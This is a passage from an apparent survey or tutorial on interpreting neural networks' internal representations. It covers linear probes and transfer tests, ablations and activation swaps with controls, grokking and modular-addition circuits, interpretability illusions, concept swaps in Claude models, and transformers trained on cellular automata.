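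Transfer can improve with learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* trained classifiers to tell apart two contexts, marked by blue and green in one set of images and by pink and khaki in another. By the end of learning, a classifier trained on one set of colours worked on the other. The correlation between cells' context preferences in the two sets rose from −0.15 at the start to 0.37 at the end.

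In one of Bogdan's tests on Llama-3.2-3B, a surface feature predicts the wrong answer. Given a text such as "A leaf and a deer", a probe had to predict whether the animal would eat the food. The probe was trained on herbivores and tested on carnivores, or the reverse, so one that had learned "leaf means yes" would be wrong about every leaf in the test. Accuracy peaked at about layer 10, close to where it peaked for the other relations between two objects.

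Bogdan first normalised the activations with respect to the food, to remove what each food contributed, but this may have made the test easier. If the averages used to normalise covered both groups of animals, the activations for a leaf with herbivores and a leaf with carnivores would be roughly opposite, and so would their labels. A probe could then pass by memorising each food, so it would be safer to test it on new foods as well.

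### How abstraction can grow with depth

Yang and colleagues' theory from July 2026 explains why parallelism might increase from layer to layer. For a network with $L$ hidden layers and no nonlinear steps, they prove that the score at layer $\ell$ satisfies

$$\text{arctanh}\, \alpha_\ell = \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right) \text{arctanh}\, \alpha_{\text{input}} + \frac{\ell}{L}\, \text{arctanh}\, \alpha_L,$$

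assuming that the weights of all the layers grow in step. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1. At the end of training, the last layer's score satisfies

$$\text{arctanh}\, \alpha_L = \frac{1}{L+1}\, \text{arctanh}\, \alpha_{\text{input}} + \frac{L}{L+1}\, \text{arctanh}\, \alpha_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{target}}$ is the parallelism of the outputs the network has to produce. In a 12-layer network with an input score of 0.2 and a target score of 0.9, $\alpha$ is about 0.29 at layer 1, 0.66 at layer 6 and 0.88 at layer 12. With only one hidden layer, $\alpha$ reaches 0.68.

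Abstraction therefore grows with depth if the targets are more abstract than the inputs, and shrinks if they are less abstract. This change doesn't require reasoning, since a network without nonlinear steps can only multiply its input by a matrix. A rising score is good evidence that later layers represent a property more consistently across contexts, but not that they carry out a sequence of logical steps.

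Several real networks follow the predicted pattern, even though they are not linear. $\alpha$ for shape rose from layer to layer in small image networks and in DINOv3, an image transformer. Among the small networks, deeper ones finished with higher scores.

Yang and colleagues also prove that, in wide two-layer networks, two common kinds of nonlinear step can't increase a positive $\alpha$ and usually reduce it. They tested this in the language model Gemma 4 E2B by removing the nonlinear step from the feedforward network just before the hidden states they measured. The score rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, such as English versus Spanish. Probes transferred at least as well for 17 of them, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

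### Probing for the rule behind a number sequence

A study from November 2026 comes close to the imagined experiment with logic rules. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained small transformers to continue number sequences. Each number depends on the previous two:

$$q_t = a_1 q_{t-1} + a_2 q_{t-2} \pmod{127}.$$

In the probing experiment, each sequence follows one of two rules, $(a_1, a_2) = (1, 1)$ or $(2, 3)$. Starting from 1 and 2, the first rule gives 3, 5, 8 and the second gives 7, 20, 61. The model has to infer the rule from the numbers alone.

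Chen and colleagues trained probes to identify the rule, using 2,000 sequences for training and 2,000 for testing. They used a separate probe for each position in the sequence and averaged the results from the third number onwards. These are the AUROCs for the four models with two layers:

| Where the probe reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.49 | 0.50, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99 |
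| Inside the feedforward network | 0.48 to 0.49 | 0.996 to 0.999 |

Probes can barely detect the rule in the first layer but read it almost perfectly in the second. This is stronger evidence for a shift from surface features to the rule than most layer-wise plots provide, because individual numbers give almost no clue to the rule, so the probe has to rely on something the network has worked out by comparing several of them. In one model, probe accuracy at the attention site stayed at chance, which shows that the result can depend heavily on where in a block the researcher looks.

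The experiment is a limited test of transfer because the probe is trained and tested on the same two rules, and the transformer itself may have trained on the test sequences. The results therefore show that the rule is easy to read from the second layer for many different sequences, but not that the layer would represent new rules in the same format.

A probe at chance doesn't prove that a network lacks a rule. Probes on the one-layer models scored about 0.48 to 0.49. Yet when Chen and colleagues gave one of these models six random numbers followed by two that fitted a rule, it continued with the correct number at least 99.5% of the time for both rules, so it must have used information about the rule in some form. That information might not have been encoded linearly, or it might have been available only after the points where the probes read.

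### What a pass or a failure supports

Passing a transfer test supports the third of the four claims in the original caption, that the grouping carries over to new conditions, but only for the kinds of change tested. Transfer from trains to trams is weaker evidence than transfer from trains to violins, because a trained network already has similar vectors for "train" and "tram". A researcher who wants to claim that the rule is independent of format also needs to train on, say, open-ended questions and test on multiple-choice ones.

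The training and test conditions may also share a shortcut, such as the words "if" and "not" or the answer "no" to most modus tollens puzzles. Running the same transfer test on word counts and on an untrained network would show whether the wording alone is enough to pass.

Reporting the probe's accuracy on each theme shows how far the abstraction extends, while an average can hide a failure. For example, a probe that scores 95% on four themes and 35% on the fifth averages 83%, although it is barely above chance on the fifth. Even a perfect score on all five does not show whether the model uses the direction that the probe found.

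If a probe fails on violin puzzles, the next step is to train and test a new one on violin puzzles alone. If that works, the hidden states contain the rule but encode it differently for violins, as in the tetrahedron. If the new probe also fails, the rule may be absent at that layer, or a linear probe may be unable to read it.

Before concluding that the encodings differ, the researcher should subtract each theme's average and check whether the accuracy is below chance. Training on more themes also helps. In the tetrahedron, one coordinate encodes shape for all four clusters, but a probe trained only on red shapes cannot separate it from the coordinate that flips for blue ones.

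A network can fail the transfer test without having memorised its training puzzles. It might have learned a separate method for each theme, in which case it would generalise to new puzzles about trains and new puzzles about violins without having a shared representation of the rule.

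## Testing whether the model uses the structure

If a probe learns the three rules from puzzles about trains and then recognises them in puzzles about violins, the hidden states contain information about the rules that carries over between topics. The model may still not use that information. Suppose the final hidden state has only two coordinates, the first for the rule and the second for the answer, and one puzzle has $h = (2, 3)$. The model scores "yes" with the weights $(0, 1)$ and "no" with $(0, -1)$, which gives 3 and −3. Changing the first coordinate from 2 to −2 changes neither score. A probe could therefore identify the rule perfectly, and a t-SNE map could show tidy clusters, even though the rule plays no part in this last step.

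Transformers can easily carry unused information, because whatever one block adds to the hidden state stays there unless a later block cancels it. A model might also work out the rule because doing so helped it predict other training texts, but still answer this puzzle by matching phrases.

The inference from "the hidden states represent the rule" to "the model uses the rule" needs four premises:

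1. The hidden states differ between puzzles with different rules.
2. The difference reflects the rule itself, not a template, a theme or an answer.
3. Later layers respond to the difference.
4. Their response changes the answer in the way that a change of rule should.

Measurements on the full vectors address the first premise, and controls for surface features and transfer tests address the second. The last two premises are about what happens downstream of the hidden state. An intervention tests them directly by changing the hidden state while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes.

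### Three interventions and their controls

The simplest intervention removes a direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 that points from one rule's average hidden state to another's, and $m$ is the average of $v \cdot h$ over all the puzzles, the researcher replaces each hidden state with

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h - m)\, v.$$

Every puzzle then has the same value along $v$, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell the rules apart. Using the average instead of zero keeps the hidden state closer to those the later layers normally receive.

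If removing the rule direction lowers accuracy from 95% to 40%, the model probably relies on that direction, but a large enough change in any direction would do some damage. A fair control moves each hidden state the same distance in a random direction. Simply removing a random direction usually changes the hidden states much less. In 768 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/768 of the variance, or 0.13%, so if the rule direction holds 5%, removing it typically moves the hidden states about six times as far.

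A swap tests a more specific prediction. Take two puzzles with the same words:

- "If the light is red, the gate is open. The light is red. Is the gate open?"
- "If the gate is open, the light is red. The light is red. Is the gate open?"

The answer to the first is "yes". The answer to the second is "can't tell", since the light might be red for another reason. Swapping the last token's whole hidden state at layer 12 would carry the answer across along with everything else, so it wouldn't test the rule. The researcher should transfer only the part along the rule direction, from puzzle $B$ to puzzle $A$:

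$$h_A' = h_A + \big(v \cdot (h_B - h_A)\big)\, v.$$

If the model uses this direction, its answer to the first puzzle should change from "yes" to "can't tell". Random damage would rarely produce that answer. One control is an equally large change in a random direction. Another takes the replacement value from a different puzzle with the same rule, which should not change the answer.

Researchers can also mask a component by replacing an attention head's output with its average or by blocking attention to chosen tokens, as Kazemian and colleagues did with their cellular automata. The matched control is to mask the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, preferably heads with outputs of similar size.

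It is easier to change one kind of information in a network without affecting another if the network keeps them apart. Ferry and colleagues therefore supplied each token's position separately at every stage of their small transformers, which reduced the need for the hidden state to encode it. They could then change which object a token seemed to belong to with less risk of also changing its location.

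### Modular addition, from a map to a mechanism

Modular addition is the best example of researchers following up a t-SNE map until they understood the network. In this kind of addition, the numbers start again after reaching some limit $p$, as on a 12-hour clock, where $10 + 3 = 1$.

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to fill in tables of this and similar operations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In one experiment, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. The network was nearly perfect on that half within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the other half. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

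They then made t-SNE maps of the output weights, with one dot for each answer. These weights are the vectors $w_k$ that the network uses to score its answers, not hidden states. On the map for modular addition, lines joining each number to the one 8 larger formed a kind of number line. On a map for a network that combined permutations of five objects, the clusters matched cosets, which are sets that divide up a group of permutations.

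The networks had to learn this structure from the tables, so the maps are good evidence that the networks learned something about the operations. Power and colleagues found clear structure in only some networks, more often in those trained with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. They presented the maps as a source of intuition. The number line suggests that the network arranges numbers in a loop, but it doesn't show how the network adds two of them.

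Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the method in a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. It had three steps:

1. Turn each number $a$ into points on several circles, $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and each $k$ gives a different circle.
2. Combine the points for $a$ and $b$ into a point for their sum, using identities such as $\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, with $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$.
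3. Give each possible answer $c$ a score based on $\sum_k \cos w_k(a + b - c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each corresponding to a circle. Several circles separate the correct answer from the wrong ones much better than one does. With a single circle, the correct answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998, so a little noise could put the wrong answer ahead. With all five circles weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer only about 2.6.

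That wrong answer differs from the correct one by 16, so on a map of such circles, a number's nearest neighbours would be the numbers 16 larger or smaller, not 1 larger or smaller. Something similar may explain why the number line on Power and colleagues' map goes up in steps of eight.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the running network. The five frequencies correspond to ten directions among the 512 neurons of the feedforward network, one sine and one cosine each:

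| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than guessing at random among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of about 4.73. With only those directions, it does slightly better than the intact network. In a separate test on the output scores, removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did not raise it. These results are strong evidence that the network uses this structure.

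The embedding also contained a sixth prominent frequency, which the later parts of the network hardly used. A picture of the embedding would have shown this frequency's circle alongside the other five, with no sign that the later parts used it less.

### What happens during the delay

Nanda and colleagues also used the key frequencies to follow the network through training. At each saved step they computed two losses. Restricted loss is the loss when the output scores keep only the key frequencies, and excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those frequencies are removed. Removing these few frequencies should barely raise the loss if the network has memorised its answers, but should raise it sharply if the network relies on the circles.

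Training had three phases. Up to about step 1,400, the network memorised the training sums without using the circles. From then until step 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually moving to the general method. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution and test loss suddenly dropped.

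A series of maps from the middle phase might therefore show circles forming thousands of steps before the test score improves.

The usual explanation is that the memorising and general solutions compete, and weight decay favours the general one because it does the same job with smaller weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise returns to memorising after further training on a smaller dataset. The long delay before generalisation isn't inevitable. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated it in algorithmic tasks such as modular addition, and also produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules.

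### Two algorithms behind the same circle

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network with circular embeddings doesn't necessarily add numbers in the same way as the network Nanda and colleagues studied. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Model A gave every token the same attention, while Model B had normal attention. Both learned circular embeddings and added correctly.

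Model B used essentially the method Nanda and colleagues had described, which adds the two numbers' angles. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock. Model A used a method they call the Pizza, which starts from the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle.

The Pizza is easiest to see on a 12-hour clock. The midpoints between 2 and 4 and between 1 and 5 both lie in the direction of 3, and the midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the direction of 9. On this clock, all three pairs add up to 6, and their midpoints are all on the line from 3 to 9. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

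The method breaks down for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The pairs 12 and 6 and 1 and 7 have different sums, but both midpoints are at the centre. The formulas for the scores show the same weakness:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is 0.87 for 2 and 4, 0.5 for 1 and 5, and 0 for 12 and 6. Under the Pizza, but not the Clock, the correct answer's score therefore depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues measured this with "distance irrelevance", which is near 0 if the distance explains most of the variation in the scores. They also checked whether small changes to the first number's embedding affect the scores in the same way as small changes to the second's, as they should if the network uses only the midpoint.

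| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Circular embeddings | Yes | Yes |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the two numbers' effects | 99% | 33% |
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

As a further test, they reduced Model A's embedding to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have thought 75% was a decent fit.

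Model A also had circles that did little. Of the six visible in its embeddings, three were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while the other three alone reached only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the weaker circles formed early in training to help with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, and that the network mostly stopped relying on them later.

Many networks learned modular addition without arranging the numbers in a circle. By a strict definition, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that added perfectly had circular embeddings. The share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

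The maps of modular addition gave researchers an excellent hypothesis, that the network places numbers on a loop and uses their positions to add. But researchers could not tell from the maps alone whether a network used the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, which of its circles mattered, or whether a network without a loop had failed to learn. To answer those questions, they had to test formulas that made different predictions and change the network itself.

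### Patterns that mislead

Researchers know exactly what a network trained on modular addition should compute, but in a language model they usually have to guess what a direction or cluster means, and they can easily guess wrong.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meaning of individual neurons in BERT's last layer by finding the sentences that activated them most. With questions from Quora, one neuron seemed to respond to the meaning of song titles. With sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences beginning with a date. With sentences from novels, the ones that activated it most were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

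Other neurons showed the same effect. For each neuron or random direction, two annotators looked for a pattern in the ten sentences that activated it most. Both found one for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

A UMAP plot helps explain this, since it showed each dataset in its own cluster. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from a different region for each dataset. Sentences in the same region tend to be similar, so they look like examples of a concept even if the direction is random. A researcher who finds that the "modus tollens direction" picks out a convincing set of puzzles should check whether random directions do the same, and whether the direction has the same meaning in another dataset.

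Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a related problem with simplified versions of a network. They simplified transformers by clustering and dimensionality reduction, using tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input and less well on new kinds. In some cases only the original generalised, and in others the simplified version generalised better. A researcher might therefore replace each puzzle's hidden state with the average of its cluster, let the model finish, and get the same answers as before, even though the clusters leave out information the model uses on new kinds of puzzle.

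This matters for any method that explains a network through a substitute. *Circuit Tracing*, for example, traces a language model's steps through a "replacement model" in which more interpretable components replace the feedforward networks. The paper checks its results with validation tools, and Friedman and colleagues' findings suggest that such checks should include unfamiliar inputs.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the criticism most relevant to t-SNE. It describes a small network that learned to report two unrelated features of its input. A linear classifier could read the easy feature directly from the input, but the hard one was highly nonlinear. An example of a nonlinear feature is whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network reported both features perfectly on new inputs. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted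 for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the main principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and little trace of the hard one.

A puzzle's theme is probably an easy feature, since single words reveal it. Its rule is probably a hard one, since it depends on how several parts of the puzzle relate. A t-SNE plot might therefore show puzzles clustered by theme, such as trains, cakes or violins, at every layer, even if the network applies the rules flawlessly.

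The imbalance arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it. A network can also encode a hard feature in several ways that aren't linear transformations of one another, and it may spread the feature's variance across more than one. The imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks. A network that had learned both features looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy feature, and very different from one that had learned only the hard feature.

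Lampinen and colleagues add the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. The intermediate results are correct but look meaningless to anyone without the key. A system can therefore compute systematically without any representation that a t-SNE map or a linear probe could reveal.

### Why representation analysis is still useful

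Homomorphic encryption shows what is possible but doesn't show what networks are likely to do. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that it is too slow for many practical uses, and that trained networks may face similar pressures towards simpler formats. They also point out that the easy features which dominate the plots do affect the network's behaviour. They criticise the plots as incomplete but do not claim that the structure in them is false.

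Looking at representations also helps researchers choose where to intervene. The hidden states of a language model have thousands of dimensions and no natural list of directions to test. Nanda and colleagues noticed that their network's activity was periodic, which suggested describing it in terms of frequencies and made their decisive experiments possible. Without that observation, they might have removed neurons one at a time and learned little.

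Lampinen and colleagues adopt a sensible working definition of a representation as a pattern of activity that researchers can reliably decode and that changes behaviour in the expected way when they alter it. On this definition, a t-SNE map can only suggest candidate representations.

### Changing a concept inside a language model

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, gives an example of such tests in large models. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated which direction in a layer's hidden states makes the model more likely to use that word, now or later in the text. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts so that each direction would reflect a general tendency rather than one context. Because the method finds directions by their effect on the output, it doesn't favour a direction merely because the hidden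 states vary a lot along it.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has to work out that the animal is a spider, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The direction for "spider" was active in the intermediate layers. The team then exchanged "spider" with "ant". If $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the amounts of the two directions $v_s$ and $v_t$ in the hidden state, the exchange is

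$$h' = h + (c_t - c_s)\, v_s + (c_s - c_t)\, v_t.$$

The swap left everything outside those two directions the same, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the same kind of swap produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals could also swap the answers just because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8". To check this, the team swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model first works out the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

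The sequence was even clearer in arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 calculated $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the values 21, 42 and 49 each topped the list of active words in turn at successively deeper layers. Swapping activations between runs confirmed that those depths mattered for the calculation. This is much better evidence of reasoning across layers than growing clusters, because the researchers predicted each step in advance and could check where it affected the answer.

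Another experiment shows directly that a model can represent something without using that representation. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its hidden states:

| Task | Result of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Still continues in Spanish |
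| Say whether the passage switches language | Still notices an inserted French sentence |

Over eight passages, "Spanish" was about equally easy to read from the hidden states in all four tasks, so a probe would have given about the same result for each. But the model used the direction in only two of them. To continue a passage in Spanish, the model must still encode in some form that the passage is Spanish, but the swap shows that it doesn't rely on this particular representation to do so.

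The experiments also support Lampinen and colleagues' warning about variance. For 90 prompts, the team built a standard probe for the unstated concept from average hidden states and divided it into two parts. The part made of word directions held only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it alone changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%. That figure fell to 6% when the team also held the relevant word directions at their normal values, so that later layers couldn't rebuild the concept there. A t-SNE map depends on distances between whole vectors, so it would mostly reflect the remainder, which had less effect on the answer.

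To test how much the model depends on these directions overall, the team removed the ten most active at each token, over a range of layers. Accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell to nearly zero when the removal was heaviest. Scores for judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed, so the removal had not impaired the model generally. As controls, the team used random directions here and random changes of the same size in a related experiment.

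The method covers only concepts that are a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The team also found little they could interpret in roughly the first third of the layers, and they don't know whether the concepts are absent there or the method fails to detect them. Swaps often failed for number words, which were only weakly active to begin with.

### What interventions leave open

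A successful intervention shows that a direction can affect the answer, but not that it is the only thing that does. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to change by using PCA, regression or clustering, so features that those methods miss never get tested. A strong change can also overwhelm other contributing mechanisms, which makes the tested one look like the only one. Choosing targets by their connections may help. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports, as an early result, that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour.

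An intervention that has little effect is also ambiguous. Networks can run several versions of an algorithm in parallel, as the networks with multiple circles do. Removing one circle might barely affect the answer even if the network normally uses it, because the other circles can still produce the answer. Removing several candidates together, as well as one at a time, makes this redundancy easier to detect.

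Swaps can even create an effect that has nothing to do with how the model normally works. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state encodes the rule, but later layers use only the second coordinate, which is 0 for every puzzle. Two puzzles with different rules have $h_A = (1, 0)$ and $h_B = (-1, 0)$. Replacing $h_A$'s component along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with $h_B$'s turns $h_A$ into $(0, -1)$. This changes the second coordinate, so the answer may change, even though that coordinate never differs between real puzzles.

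Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods which search for a direction to swap may produce "interpretability illusions" of this sort. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it includes perfectly good explanations, and that the examples found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. Whichever side is right, the toy example is a reason to be more suspicious of a direction that an optimiser chose for its large effect on the answer than of the difference between the two rules' average hidden states. That difference points along the first coordinate only, and a swap in that direction correctly has no effect.

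A network can use a structure without having learned a general rule. For example, a network trained on random labels also needs its clusters, and removing the directions between them would ruin its training score. The intervention should therefore use puzzles the network has never seen and a direction estimated from puzzles with other themes. A researcher could estimate the rule direction from puzzles about trains, then use it to swap the rule in new puzzles about violins. If the answers change to match the new rule, and random changes of the same size have little effect, the experiment is evidence that the direction transfers across themes and that the network uses it.

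## Two published claims judged step by step

Two papers from 2026 report that transformers build general structure partway through their layers, but on different evidence. Kazemian and colleagues trained small transformers on puzzles with known rules and drew t-SNE maps of every stage. In *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues measured the hidden states of existing language models, and their main argument does not depend on a map. Each paper can support up to four claims: that points group on the map, that hidden states group in the original space, that the grouping carries over to new conditions, and that the model uses the grouping.

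### Predicting cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update together by one local rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Those three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight answers, and there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. This is Rule 110:

| Pattern | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
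|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Kazemian and colleagues gave a two-layer transformer the first four rows of a 16-cell automaton as one long string, without the rule. It then had to predict the next six rows, cell by cell.

If the three cells that determine the next value are 110, a simple way to do this is to find an earlier 110 and copy the value that followed. The team proved that two layers are enough. The first gathers the relevant cells from the previous row, and the second finds earlier cells with the same pattern. They call this circuit a spatial induction head.

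In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained transformers that predicted the next state accurately under many rules. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to predict several steps ahead without the states in between. The newer transformers avoid this difficulty because they write out every row.

### Maps of the five stages

For the maps, Kazemian and colleagues used only rules held out of training. They collected hidden states at five stages: after the input embedding, after the attention in each layer, and after the feedforward network in each layer. They took 800 hidden states for each of the eight patterns, which gave 6,400 per stage. The correct next value was 0 for half of each 800 and 1 for the other half. They used PCA to reduce the 128 coordinates to 50, then ran t-SNE separately for each stage with a perplexity of 30, a PCA starting layout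 and a single seed.

After the first layer's feedforward network, the dots cluster by pattern. After the second layer's attention, they cluster by next value.

The balanced sampling makes these maps more informative than most because the same pattern leads to 0 under some rules and to 1 under others. Hidden states therefore can't separate by next value merely because they separate by pattern. Between the two stages, the network must have used the earlier rows to compute which value the current rule assigns to this pattern.

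Even so, any accurate predictor must separate the two next values in its final hidden states. The only new information in the map is that this separation is already visible before the last feedforward network. The clustering by pattern is more interesting, because high accuracy doesn't determine whether or where it appears.

The maps would be more convincing with several seeds and perplexities, and with an untrained copy for comparison. An untrained copy would probably not separate the eight patterns well, because a cell's starting vector contains only its own value and position, and random attention would mix in many irrelevant cells. This is a guess, but testing it would take little compute.

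A second set of maps shows that how distinct the clusters look can be a poor guide to performance. In a two-dimensional version of the task, each cell depends on five cells, which gives 32 patterns, and the clusters are less distinct. Yet the network for this version got 100.0% of test sequences completely right, compared with 99.9% for the network with more distinct clusters. Kazemian and colleagues warn that a lack of clear clusters does not mean the information is absent.

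None of the maps is coloured by rule, and if one were, the rules might appear mixed together. A network that looks up earlier cases doesn't need to represent which of the 256 rules applies, so it could generalise perfectly to new rules without forming a cluster for any of them.

### What supports the cellular-automaton claim

The accuracy on new rules is the best evidence. Kazemian and colleagues used 203 of the 256 rules for training, 28 for choosing the best saved copy of the model and 25 for testing. They put rules in the same set if they were mirror images of each other or differed only in swapping the roles of 0 and 1, so no test rule was a mirrored or swapped version of a training rule.

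Suppose a network had instead memorised the 203 training rules and applied whichever came closest. If that rule gave the wrong answer for one of the eight patterns, and all patterns were equally common, the network would get 87.5% of cells right and make at least one mistake in a large share of the 96-cell sequences. The real network made a mistake in about one sequence in a thousand. When it built on its own predictions, it still got 99.99% of cells right.

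Larger versions of the task make memorisation even less plausible. With three possible values per cell, there are about 7.6 trillion rules. The network trained on 3.6 million of them, and its accuracy on unseen rules was just as high.

The team also tested random rules, which give each pattern a probability for each next value. Every sequence had its own rule, so no stored rule could help. The best possible prediction comes from counting. If pattern $c$ has occurred $n_c$ times, and value $y$ followed it $n_{c,y}$ times, then with two possible values the probability of $y$ is

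$$\frac{n_{c,y} + 1}{n_c + 2}.$$

If 110 has occurred five times and 1 followed every time, this gives $6/7$, or about 0.86. The networks' predictions differed from those of the counting method by less than 0.005 nats on average.

The team trained linear probes on the full vectors to find out what the hidden states contain. They trained each probe on 15 of the 25 test rules, tuned it on five and tested it on the other five, rotating the groups so that every rule was used for testing. One probe predicted the pattern and another predicted the probabilities from the counting method. The second is the harder test of transfer because the correct probabilities for a given pattern change from rule to rule.

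The theory also predicted where each probe should succeed, depending on the network's design. With one attention head in the first layer, the pattern should become readable only after the feedforward network. With four heads, one for each cell the network needs, it should be readable straight after attention. The probes matched both predictions, which is much better evidence than a curve that simply rises with depth, because the theory could easily have been wrong about the location.

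Finally, the team blocked attention while the network ran. For each prediction, they set attention to the cells identified by the theory to zero and rescaled the remaining attention. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen cells. Over 20,000 sequences, accuracy fell when they blocked the cells identified by the theory but changed little when they blocked random cells.

This control is weaker than it looks because the network directs much of its attention to the predicted cells. Random cells probably received little to begin with, so blocking them would hardly matter in any network. A stricter control would remove the same amount of attention rather than the same number of cells. The predicted cells also hold information that any successful method needs, since an unseen rule's answer for 110 can only come from places where 110 occurred. The experiment therefore shows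 where the network gets its information, which is what the theory is about, but not that the later computation uses the clusters on the map.

A researcher could test that directly by replacing the part of the hidden state that encodes 110 with the part that encodes 100, just after the first layer. Under Rule 110, the network's prediction should then change from 1 to 0.

Even without that swap, the paper supports the strong conclusion that these transformers learned a general look-up procedure and can apply it to rules that were not in their training data. The evidence does not cover new grid sizes. The team trained separate networks for an illustration with rows of 64 cells.

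### Locating "abstraction" in language models

Zhang and colleagues make the broader claim that the middle layers of language models turn information about individual words into representations of abstract rules. They mainly studied Qwen3-8B-Base and repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma3-12B and two other Qwen models.

They first looked for the attention heads responsible. They recorded the length of each head's output vector at every step while the model answered problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths questions. For each pair of heads, they estimated synergy, the information available only from the two heads together, and redundancy, the information present in both. They called a head "abstract" if synergy tended to persist from one step to the next, and "memory" if redundancy did. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the abstract heads were concentrated in layers 11 to 23.

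This locates a statistical property, and "abstract" is only the team's name for it. A vector's length leaves out its direction, where a rule would most likely show up. The outputs $(3, 4)$ and $(-3, -4)$ point in opposite directions but both have length 5, so a head could switch between two rules without changing this measure.

### Geometry and alignment across vocabularies

Zhang and colleagues next measured intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which hidden states vary locally. They took up to 30 generated tokens from each of 50 GSM8K answers and compared each hidden state with its 20 nearest neighbours. The estimate was lower in the middle layers, which they interpret as a sign of compact, rule-level structure.

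Cheng and colleagues found a peak in intrinsic dimension where their language models became more abstract, so the two teams read opposite results as signs of abstraction. The choice of inputs may explain part of the disagreement. With 30 tokens per answer, most of a hidden state's 20 nearest neighbours could come from the same answer. Successive tokens form a path, and a path has a low dimension whatever the text is about. In any case, measuring intrinsic dimension uses no rule labels, so it can't show that hidden states group by rule.

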